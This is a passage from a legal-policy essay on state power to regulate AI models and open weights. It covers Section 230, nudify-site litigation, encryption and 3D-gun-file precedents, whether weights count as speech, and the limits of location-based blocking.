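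Section 230 is therefore a serious threat to the host rule, though no court appears to have applied it to weights. The host's position is weaker if it modifies the model, or runs it and returns an image to the user, because it has then arguably helped create the result. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content. A state may thus have more room to regulate a company that sells access to an open-weight model than one that only distributes the weights.

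### Rules on use and supply

Many state rules govern how people use a model, so they apply the same way wherever the model was developed. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes several that Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. Doctors and other licensed providers must be able to use their own judgment when AI is part of a patient's care. Other new laws prohibit deleting a digital watermark and update the state's protections against AI impersonation.

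The dismissal rule still applies to an employer in Fresno that downloads a foreign model and runs it in its own office, and the state can discover violations through employment records, inspectors and aggrieved workers. The state is much less likely to find a person who removes a watermark at home, unless the altered picture spreads and someone traces it.

A state can also regulate the things people need to turn a model's advice into harm. One of the September laws, AB 1864, requires gene-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, to verify their customers and check what they ship. A biologist with bad intentions might get instructions from a private copy of a model but still have to buy the DNA from a company that checks. The protection depends on whether a supplier elsewhere would fill the same order without checking.

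Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, as quoted in Farlow's *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, makes a person liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's image, voice or likeness without permission. This covers specialised tools, such as a model fine-tuned to imitate one singer, but not a general image generator that could also imitate her. A website that hosted the singer model would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and appeals courts disagree about whether that exception includes rights created by states.

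### Sexual-image tools and the San Francisco suit

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude. In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 nudify websites on behalf of the people of California. His office counted more than 200 million visits to the sites in the first half of that year. The complaint alleged that the operators used open-source image models that people had adapted to produce pornography.

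Chiu used California's unfair-competition law, which lets government lawyers seek penalties and court orders against businesses that break other laws. Some of the operators were abroad. By mid-2025, his office reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer available in California. One operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites.

The suit targeted people who sold a service built on open weights, but it left the weights in circulation. Closing the websites still matters because most visitors wanted a result in a few clicks and may not have had the skill or hardware to run a model themselves. But a new operator can build another service from the same weights, so the state may have to sue again.

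California has since made it easier to act against the companies that keep these sites running. AB 621, a 2025 law on non-consensual deepfake pornography that Pillsbury lists among the state's AI laws, covers people who create or knowingly distribute the images. It also presumes that a company is in violation if it keeps helping a deepfake pornography service operate for more than 30 days after a prosecutor gives it evidence of that help. A payment processor or web host with thousands of lawful customers has little reason to defend one nudify site.

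Minnesota went further and banned tools that make fake nudes of real people. xAI is challenging that law on First Amendment grounds. A ban on tools may stop a service before it harms anyone, but it needs careful wording because many general image models can produce the same pictures after modification.

### Government devices and contracts

A state has the most direct control over its own computers. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Officials worried that the app would send government data to China or help the Chinese government with surveillance and censorship.

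A ban on the app does not necessarily cover the weights. An agency could run a DeepSeek model on its own servers without sending anything to the developer, but the model might still give biased answers or write insecure code. A state worried about those problems has to write a ban that names the models as well as the app and covers services that contractors build on them. Otherwise an agency might buy an American product without knowing that it contains a Chinese model.

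Purchasing rules can affect more than the government's own use of AI. A state could require its contractors to identify the models they use, test them for security flaws and keep records. A contractor might then apply the same checks for its other customers.

The Dormant Commerce Clause generally does not stop a state from choosing what it buys. But in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma. The law was meant to influence Burma's government, and it interfered with federal sanctions. A rule against putting a risky app on a state laptop is easier to defend than a refusal to deal with any company that has ever used a Chinese model.

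### A model downloaded in Chicago

Suppose a company in Shenzhen publishes the weights of an image model. A man in Chicago downloads them from a website based in New York, rents a chip from a cloud company in Virginia and fine-tunes the model on photographs of a colleague. He then posts fake nude images of her on a social media site based in California.

| Who | What the colleague or Illinois could seek | Main difficulty |
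| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer in Shenzhen | Damages for releasing an unsafe product | Bringing the company before an Illinois court, and proving that its release caused the harm |
| Download site in New York | Damages for distributing the weights | Section 230 |
| Cloud company in Virginia | Records that identify the man, and closure of his account | It probably knew nothing about his plans |
| The man in Chicago | Damages, an order to stop and possibly criminal penalties | Identifying him and collecting the money |
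| Social media site in California | Removal of the images | Section 230 blocks most state claims for damages |

Illinois's frontier law does not help, because an image generator is unlikely to meet its definition of a frontier model and the law places no duties on the download site. California's host rule does not help either, because the man is not a California resident. If the model marked its images by default, that could help the colleague prove the images were fake, but the man may have switched the marking off.

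The man is the best defendant. Illinois lets people sue over the intentional distribution of private sexual images, and since 2024 the law has included digitally altered ones. The colleague can recover her losses or up to $10,000 in statutory damages, whichever is greater, and ask the court to prohibit further distribution. She does not have to show how he trained the model or where he got it. But the law covers only sharing images or threatening to share them, so she would have had no claim if he had kept them on his own computer, and she might never have learned of them.

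The cloud company may be more useful as a source of evidence than as a defendant. Its payment and login records could connect an anonymous account to the man's name. If he had used his own graphics card, the colleague would have had to rely on records from the social media site or his internet provider.

She also needs the images taken down. An Illinois court can order the man to delete his copies, but strangers may have saved their own. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires the social media site to remove the images within 48 hours of a valid request. These remedies don't affect the Shenzhen company's weights, which anyone in Chicago can still download.

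If the man turned his modified model into a paid nudify service, the state would have more people to pursue. He would need customers, a web address and a way to take payments, all of which would leave traceable records. The attorney general could use consumer-protection law against him and ask his suppliers to stop serving him. California could also act if he served people there.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that results in discrimination against protected groups. If a Chicago employer discriminated in this way by using a downloaded model to reject job applicants, an applicant could bring a claim against the employer wherever the model came from. Her main difficulty would be discovering that a model was involved in the decision, so the act also requires employers to give notice when they use AI for hiring.

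## Lessons from controls on encryption and other computer files

Governments tried to control the spread of computer files long before anyone published model weights. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software. Since 2018 New Jersey has made it a crime to send files for 3D-printing a gun to most people in the state. These restrictions and the lawsuits over them are the closest precedents for a state ban on sharing weights.

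### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The length of the key, in bits, determines how many keys an attacker might have to try. Until late 1996 the State Department classed most encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. Companies could usually get approval for mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits:

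2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

1.1 × 10¹² keys ÷ 10⁶ keys per second = 1.1 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 13 days

A computer that tested a million keys per second could try every 40-bit key in about two weeks. Each extra bit doubles the work, and no computer could try every 128-bit key.

US export controls on encryption did not limit what Americans could use at home. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a history of the debate in Congress, explains that the Clinton administration hoped to influence domestic products too, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. States that regulate AI developers benefit from the same reluctance.

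In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993 into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

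Officials treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that contained encryption code, but refused permission to export a disk with the same code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned a newer version from more than 6,000 printed pages, corrected the scanning errors and released a working program without anyone having exported any software.

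The government relaxed the rules in stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less strict export list. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to developing key recovery, which would let the authorities obtain a user's key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998, a few months after a purpose-built machine had broken a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government. Some limits remained, including limits on exports to sanctioned countries.

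### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the export rules argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tested that claim in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* by counting the products available. They found 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms. An industry coalition, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped pay for the work.

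The report also describes Brokat, a German company that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. George Washington University's page about the project, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, describes the count as "arguably leading to changes" in the rules. Court cases, industry lobbying and the growth of online commerce were also adding to the pressure for change.

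*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the earlier survey, this time because American and British officials wanted companies to give police a way to read encrypted data. It found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were free and 34 percent were open source. Some products could also move easily between countries. When the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Also in 2014, the company Silent Circle moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland.

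Schneier and colleagues concluded that criminals who cared about secrecy would switch to a foreign product, so a national mandate would mostly affect innocent people. But their count of products doesn't show how many people used each one, and they acknowledged that the most widely used products were American. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the export rules may have discouraged its makers from improving security. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in the programs most people used, but failed to keep it from anyone willing to look for it.

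### Two state bills on locked phones

In 2016 legislators in New York and California tried to restrict phone encryption through sales rules, as the federal government had earlier tried to do through export rules. By then Apple and Google were selling phones that they could not unlock. New York's bill would have penalised a seller $2,500 for each phone made from 2016 onwards that its manufacturer or operating-system provider could not decrypt. California's bill began with a similar penalty for phones made from 2017, but its author later amended it to target companies that could not carry out a court's decryption order.

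The California bill died in the Assembly's privacy committee in April 2016 without a vote, and the New York bill never got out of committee. Members of Congress had meanwhile proposed a federal law to stop states from passing such rules, but it also failed.

A sales rule is easier to enforce for phones than for weights, because phones are physical products made by a few companies and usually sold in shops. But a New Yorker could still have bought a phone in New Jersey, or installed one of the free foreign messaging programs in Schneier's survey. Manufacturers would have had to either make a less secure phone for two states or weaken the phone they sold to everyone. Under the pork ruling, forcing that choice on them would probably not have been enough to make the bills unconstitutional.

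### When code counts as speech

The encryption rules also led to the court rulings behind the slogan "code is speech". The courts distinguished source code, which people write and read in a programming language, from object code, the version that a computer runs.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him. They found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. They also found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion, with no assurance of prompt review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never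 happened, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

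*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a website that published a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The same program led to a California ruling on personal jurisdiction, *Pavlovich v. Superior Court*. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that both source and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another, but it upheld the ban on distributing the program because the law targeted what the code did to a DVD, not any idea it conveyed. Of these three rulings, only *Corley* both decided whether a restriction could stand and remains in force.

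### New Jersey's ban on gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files in 2013 for 3D printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department ordered the company to take them down under the arms-export rules, but people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days and were already sharing copies elsewhere. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend the federal restriction while the company's lawsuit continued. The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish.

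New Jersey then acted alone. Its attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in July 2018, and in November the legislature passed a law making it a crime to distribute gun-printing files to "a person in New Jersey" who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or a gun part. Because the offence depends on where the recipient is, the law has a much clearer connection to the state than a ban on publishing anywhere would.

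Defense Distributed sued in Texas, and the two sides spent years disputing which court should hear the case. A Texas judge dismissed the claims against New Jersey for lack of personal jurisdiction, the Fifth Circuit revived them, and the judge then transferred them to New Jersey. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit held that the transfer was a mistake, but it no longer had the power to bring the claims back, so it had the Texas court ask for their return. The New Jersey court refused. The Fifth Circuit never decided whether New Jersey's ban was constitutional.

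The Third Circuit ruled for New Jersey in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code, but does not cover "purely functional code". She rejected a comparison between code and a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. Borrowing an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to rob one.

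Under the ruling, a court must consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't contain enough of this information. The complaint did not explain which of the company's files the law covered or what ideas they conveyed, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. Krause did not decide whether the gun files are speech, or whether the ban would survive if they are. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by the gun-control organisation Everytown Law, therefore goes too far in presenting the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict such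 files. The company's claims under the Commerce Clause and the federal law that contains Section 230 were not part of the appeal.

The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) claims that the federal appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the justices requested a response in September, so at least one of them was interested. The Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

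New Jersey's action changed how Defense Distributed behaved. The distributor took its files offline in July 2018 and for some months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. Its website has offered them again since 2020, but now screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the files became harder to get in New Jersey. The law probably has little effect on anyone determined to get them, because copies of the Liberator files have circulated since 2013 and pseudonymous designers have later shared files for more capable guns. The same law also makes it a crime to print a gun without a manufacturer's licence, so the state does not depend entirely on stopping the files.

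### Are weights speech?

No appeals court has decided whether publishing weights is speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that it usually isn't. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't tell what a model does by reading its billions of weights. People share weights mainly so that computers can run them. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree that sharing them is conduct.

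Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in *Bernstein*. But the court expressed no opinion on object code because the evidence did not address its expressive uses, and *Corley* held that object code can be speech. The comparison therefore helps a state less than they suggest.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models.

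Weights may qualify for First Amendment protection even though nobody writes them by hand. Courts protect photographs, although a camera records the image automatically. A developer chooses the training data and the behavior to reward, much as a photographer chooses the subject. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) compares such choices to a newspaper editor's. However, a developer's choices become visible only when someone runs the model, whereas a viewer can see what a photograph shows.

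The best argument for protection may rest on the rights of users. Barthold, who defends AI systems' outputs rather than their weights, cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, such as a magazine from China. If Americans have a right to receive a model's answers, a ban on downloading a Chinese model might infringe it. He also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for an obscene book without showing that he knew about it. A website that distributes thousands of models could make a similar argument.

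Rozenshtein partly agrees, accepting that a government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code isn't itself speech, and that users may likewise have a right to use AI models. But he thinks they seldom need the weights, because most people use models through a hosted service. That argument is weaker for a researcher who wants to examine a model's internal workings, or a hospital that can't send patient records to another company.

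Under the Third Circuit's test, a publisher of weights would have to show how people use them to communicate. It could describe how researchers share weights so that others can check their results or look for hidden behavior. That might be enough to get a court to consider the restriction itself, which Defense Distributed failed to do.

The state's reason for the restriction would then matter a great deal. If the state wanted to stop a model from breaking into computers by itself, it could compare the weights to the DVD program in *Corley*. If it objected to the information a model provides about viruses, a court might conclude that the state was regulating information because of its content, which is much harder to justify.

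A state would also have to choose between a ban and an approval system. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a rule requiring approval before release if it has proper procedural safeguards. After *Bernstein*, those safeguards should include clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a court. Mark and Scher think a rule against publishing AI research would be much harder to defend.

A state could therefore restrict weights and leave papers and training code alone. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that openness in AI is a matter of degree, since a developer can release some components and withhold others. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, federal officials avoided the problem in January 2025 by exempting published weights from an export rule, then abandoned the rule that May.

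### How weights differ from encryption

Even if a ban on sharing weights survived in court, a state would still have to enforce it. Some differences between weights and earlier files make enforcement easier, and others make it harder.

| | Encryption software, 1990s | Files for 3D-printed guns | Leading open-weight models, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Often small enough for a floppy disk | Usually a few megabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes or more |
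| Hardware needed | An ordinary computer | A 3D printer costing a few hundred dollars | Specialised servers for the largest models |
| Making a new one | A skilled programmer with published methods | A skilled designer with a printer | A large team and thousands of chips |
| Producers | Hundreds of companies, plus volunteers | Many hobbyists | A small number of companies, the strongest of them Chinese |

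Size is less of an obstacle than it looks. The printed-book route would be hopeless for weights. Printing the 594 gigabytes of Kimi K2 Thinking, with two characters for each byte and 3,000 characters to a page, would require:

594 × 10⁹ bytes × 2 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 400 million pages

But nobody needs to print a file that they can download in an hour or two.

A bigger difference is that model weights are much harder to recreate than encryption software. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, so a programmer in another country could write an equivalent of a blocked program. Someone who reads a technical report about Kimi K3 can't recreate its weights without an enormous amount of computing. The few companies able to train such a model could keep the weights from the public if none of them released theirs, which was never possible with encryption.

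The hardware needed to run AI models also gives a state more to regulate than PGP did, at least for the largest models. PGP ran on almost any computer, so its users did not depend on hosting companies.

Delay is also worth more for model weights than for encryption software. A good encryption program can protect messages for decades, so keeping it from someone for a year achieves little if they eventually get it. If a developer holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, even a few months could let software companies fix many of those flaws first. The model could still do harm once people had it.

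The encryption controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys introduced to comply with the controls, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. A state that required a deliberate weakness in a widely used model could cause a similar problem.

In other ways, weights are harder to control than encryption. Two people need compatible encryption to exchange secret messages, so police could read most email as long as the popular programs did not encrypt it. A person planning a cyberattack can act alone with one copy of a model. Controls on only the most convenient products would have little effect on that person, though they could still reduce casual misuse.

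Having only a few producers to regulate helps a government only if it has power over them. R Street's *Model Panic* (2026) applies the old argument about foreign products to AI. Federal officials shut off access to two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began. R Street also reports that two security firms used older open-weight models to get results comparable to those of Claude Mythos on the same software. Mythos had already found flaws in that software, and knowing this probably made the firms' search easier.

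*Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that rising costs and secrecy might increase the lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones. A longer lag would weaken the argument against controls based on the availability of foreign substitutes, but the lag was still short in late 2026.

Some controls would still be useful even if a perfect substitute existed. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) argued that policymakers should consider how much an open model adds to the dangers people already face from other models and the internet. It relied partly on early-2024 studies that found no statistically significant increase in people's ability to plan a biological attack. Those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026, but the comparison is still the right one. The first open-weight model with a dangerous new ability adds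 more risk than the tenth, so a state gains most by influencing the developer that would otherwise publish first.

When the federal government tried to control encryption, it had customs officers, national criminal law and foreign partners. In December 1998 the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and technology exports, extended their controls to some mass-market encryption. Shehadeh (1999), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports*, nevertheless judged the arrangement ineffective. A state has no customs border with its neighbours and cannot inspect what its residents download.

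New Jersey's law is a more realistic model for a state because it concerns recipients inside the state and gives known distributors a way to comply. A similar law on weights could require download sites to turn away people in the state, as Defense Distributed does, though residents could still get copies elsewhere.

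## Remote inference and the record of location-based blocking

A state has more influence over a model that runs on a company's servers than over one stored on someone's own computer. A company that provides remote inference handles every request and always sees the internet address to which it sends the answer. It usually also has an account for each regular user, and sometimes a payment card. The company can use this information to treat users in one state differently from everyone else.

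A person who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to deal with any company. A developer could publish the weights with software that checks the computer's location, but anyone could run the same weights with different software.

An open-weight model on a hosting company's servers falls in between. The host can know as much about its users as the developer of a closed model does. But several hosts may offer the same model, so a user turned away by one host can try another.

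Many people also reach a hosted model through another company's app. The model's developer then sees requests from the app's servers and may not know where the app's users are. A rule that depends on the user's location therefore works best if it binds the company that runs the app.

### How a service finds a user's location

Every device on the internet uses an IP address, a number that tells other computers where to send data. Internet providers hold these addresses in blocks, and commercial databases list the approximate location where each block is used. A website can use these databases to estimate a visitor's location and apply the rules for that place. These estimates are more reliable for countries than for states, partly because a mobile network may route a customer's traffic through a city in another state.

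A phone can report a more exact position if its owner allows it. A billing address shows where a customer probably lives, but not where they are at the moment. The difference matters because some laws protect a state's residents wherever they go, while others protect anyone in the state.

A virtual private network (VPN) defeats the IP lookup. The user's device sends encrypted traffic to the VPN company's server, which passes it on, so the website receives the server's address instead of the user's. If a person in Dallas chooses a server in Toronto, the website will apply the rules for Ontario. VPNs cost a few dollars a month, and some are free.

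A website can refuse traffic from known VPN servers, but few seem to try. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of European age checks, tested 154 adult websites with two commercial VPNs. Only one site appeared to block them, and it still accepted connections from the kind of cloud servers that VPNs use. Two others checked every visitor's age in all 20-plus jurisdictions tested, so using a VPN to appear elsewhere would not avoid the check. AI companies that block VPNs can also shut out business users, because many businesses route their employees' traffic through one.

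An AI service with paid accounts has better evidence of where its users are than a free video site does. If a customer with an Illinois credit card always seems to be in Canada, the company has reason to suspect a VPN. A chatbot that works without an account has little evidence of location besides the IP address.

| How a person uses the model | Who can check the location | How a person can avoid the check |
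| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model through a service | Developer, or the company that runs the app | VPN |
| Open-weight model on a host's servers | Host, or the company that runs the app | VPN, or a different host |
| Downloading the weights | Download site | VPN, or a copy from someone else |
| Running weights already downloaded | Nobody | No check to avoid |

### *Pataki* and the cases that followed

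In 1996 New York made it a felony to use a computer to send minors sexual material that was harmful to them. Libraries, booksellers, internet providers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the law, and Judge Loretta Preska of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked it in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997).

*Judge Preska's Ruling Granting a Preliminary Injunction in ALA v. Pataki* lists the law's defences. They protected publishers that had tried to check a reader's age or had required a credit card, but none covered attempts to keep New Yorkers out. Such a defence would have been of little use at the time. Preska found that someone who posted a web page could not exclude readers in a particular state, or even know which states they were in. One witness, while demonstrating the internet in the New York courtroom, received an email from a colleague who thought she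 was in Cincinnati.

Preska found that the law probably violated the Dormant Commerce Clause for three reasons. First, it regulated communications wholly outside New York, since a Californian who wrote for other Californians could not stop New Yorkers from reading. Second, its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefit. Third, she compared the internet to a highway or railway and concluded that only Congress could regulate it, because inconsistent state rules might paralyse it.

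Federal appeals courts used similar reasoning against laws in New Mexico (1999), Vermont (2003) and Virginia (2004), and also found free-speech violations in each case. In the Vermont case, the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in New York, predicted that judges would soon see the internet as needing a single national rule, but states have passed hundreds of internet laws since then.

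State laws on spam, or unwanted commercial email, fared better. Washington had enforced its ban on misleading subject lines and disguised senders against a man in Oregon, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the law in *State v. Heckel* (2001). The law applied if the sender knew, or had reason to know, that a recipient lived in Washington. The court considered the burden slight because the law only required senders to be honest. A California appeals court upheld its own state's spam law in 2002.

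The difficulty of compliance explains much of the difference between these cases and *Pataki*. A sender who doesn't know where the recipients live can still comply by putting an honest subject line on every message. To avoid liability under New York's law, a publisher would have had to check every reader's age or withhold lawful material from adults across the country.

### *Paxton* and what the Harvard essay infers from it

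Texas's House Bill 1181 requires a commercial website to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025.

The case was about free speech. In 2004 the Court had found that a federal law meant to protect minors from sexual material online was probably unconstitutional. This time it applied a less stringent test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). In *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, Howe (2025) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas considered the burden on adults modest and noted that pornography sites and other industries already used the methods Texas required.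 In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued for the strictest test because the law impeded adults' access to protected speech based on its content.

The Harvard Law Review essay on *Pataki* and *Paxton* points out that today's platforms can detect locations and verify identities. It infers that the factual premise of *Pataki* no longer holds, and that a burden courts once considered clearly excessive under the Commerce Clause may now be incidental.

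For hosted models, the inference is sound. A chatbot provider can look up a user's location before it answers, so it can block users in a particular state, which Preska thought no publisher could do. VPNs don't change this much if the law excuses companies that make reasonable efforts to keep a state's residents out.

More of *Pataki*'s reasoning still holds for open weights. A download site can check a visitor's location, but a downloaded copy has no location control, so the developer is in much the same position as the owner of a web page in 1997. The essay is compatible with this argument, since it predicts that Commerce Clause challenges will depend on concrete evidence that a company can't comply or that the burden is excessive.

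### What happened when states required age checks

The laws on pornography sites are the best evidence of how location-based rules work in practice. Louisiana's took effect in January 2023, and 24 other states followed. Most of these laws required sites to block only minors. But Pornhub, the most visited adult site, responded in nearly all of these states by blocking every visitor with a local IP address, including adults.

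Pornhub stayed in Louisiana, where it could use a third-party system that told it only whether a visitor was over 18. Most other states required identity documents, other personal data or face scans. The details of a rule can therefore affect whether a company complies or leaves. XVideos and XNXX, whose parent company is Czech, ignored the age-verification laws.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, measured the effect of age-verification laws on Google searches between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened in a state if it had not passed the law, based on trends in states that had no such law. They registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, and checked the results by varying the method in thousands of ways.

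In the three months after a law took effect, compared with that estimate:

- searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent
- searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent
- searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 percent
- searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3 percent.

The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same changes for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs. Each percentage is relative to that site's own search volume, so the figures for the two sites don't cancel out. The figures measure searches rather than visits, although the two were strongly correlated for both sites. Google assigns a search to a state by IP address, so it counts a search made through a VPN in the wrong place.

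Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 people who had let a research company monitor their devices. The company knew where the panel members lived, and its software recorded their visits whether or not they used a VPN. The economists compared changes in states that Pornhub had left with changes in states where it was still available. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites before the restrictions:

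| What happened afterwards | Hours |
| --- | --- |
| Remained on sites that ignored the laws | 50 |
| Remained on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the laws | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

People had spent 50 hours on sites that later restricted access, and they still spent 30 hours there, or 60 percent as much, after the restrictions. Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in the affected states still spent on restricted sites, rather than observing it directly. A small part of that time may have come from people who verified their age. They found no sign that users moved to obscure sites outside the top 25.

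The panel includes no minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, and doesn't record private browsing. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues don't claim to know whether the laws affected teenagers more or less than adults.

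An AI provider with paid accounts could probably enforce a location block better than Pornhub, which had only IP addresses. The bigger problem in these results is that half of viewing time was already on sites that ignored the laws. If a state restricted a feature of American chatbots, a Chinese service or a foreign host of open weights could ignore the restriction, as XVideos ignored these laws.

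A drop of a tenth might still be worthwhile for a state that wants fewer teenagers to use manipulative chatbots, but a determined attacker could easily use a VPN to get around location-based blocking.

### Quebec's attempt to block gambling sites

If foreign companies ignore a rule, a government might ask internet providers to block them. Quebec tried this with online gambling. In its 2015 budget, the province announced a change to the Consumer Protection Act that would require internet providers to block gambling sites listed as illegal by Loto-Québec, the province's own gambling company. A trial judge struck down the change in July 2018, and the Quebec Court of Appeal agreed on 5 May 2021.

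Canada's constitution divides subjects between the provinces and the federal Parliament, so a court has to decide what a law is mainly about. Quebec argued that this law was about consumer protection, which is a provincial matter. The Court of Appeal found that government reports and the legislative debate had focused on Loto-Québec's revenue. It also noted that Loto-Québec ran the scheme, while the Consumer Protection Office administered the rest of the act.

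The Quebec Court of Appeal concluded that the province's site-blocking law mainly regulated internet providers. Fasken's *Québec Court of Appeal Strikes Down Provincial Site-blocking Law* (2021) describes how the judges extended to the internet old rulings that treat telegraph, telephone and cable television networks as a federal matter. The judges also noted that because providers' networks cross provincial borders, a block for Quebec would have affected people in neighbouring provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada (2022) refused to hear Quebec's appeal.

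The ruling would be an obstacle to any province that ordered internet providers to block a foreign chatbot or a site that distributes weights. But the Court of Appeal stressed that provinces can affect online business through their power over contracts and civil rights. Fasken explains that the main defect was that Quebec had regulated intermediaries as intermediaries instead of regulating how the gambling companies did business.

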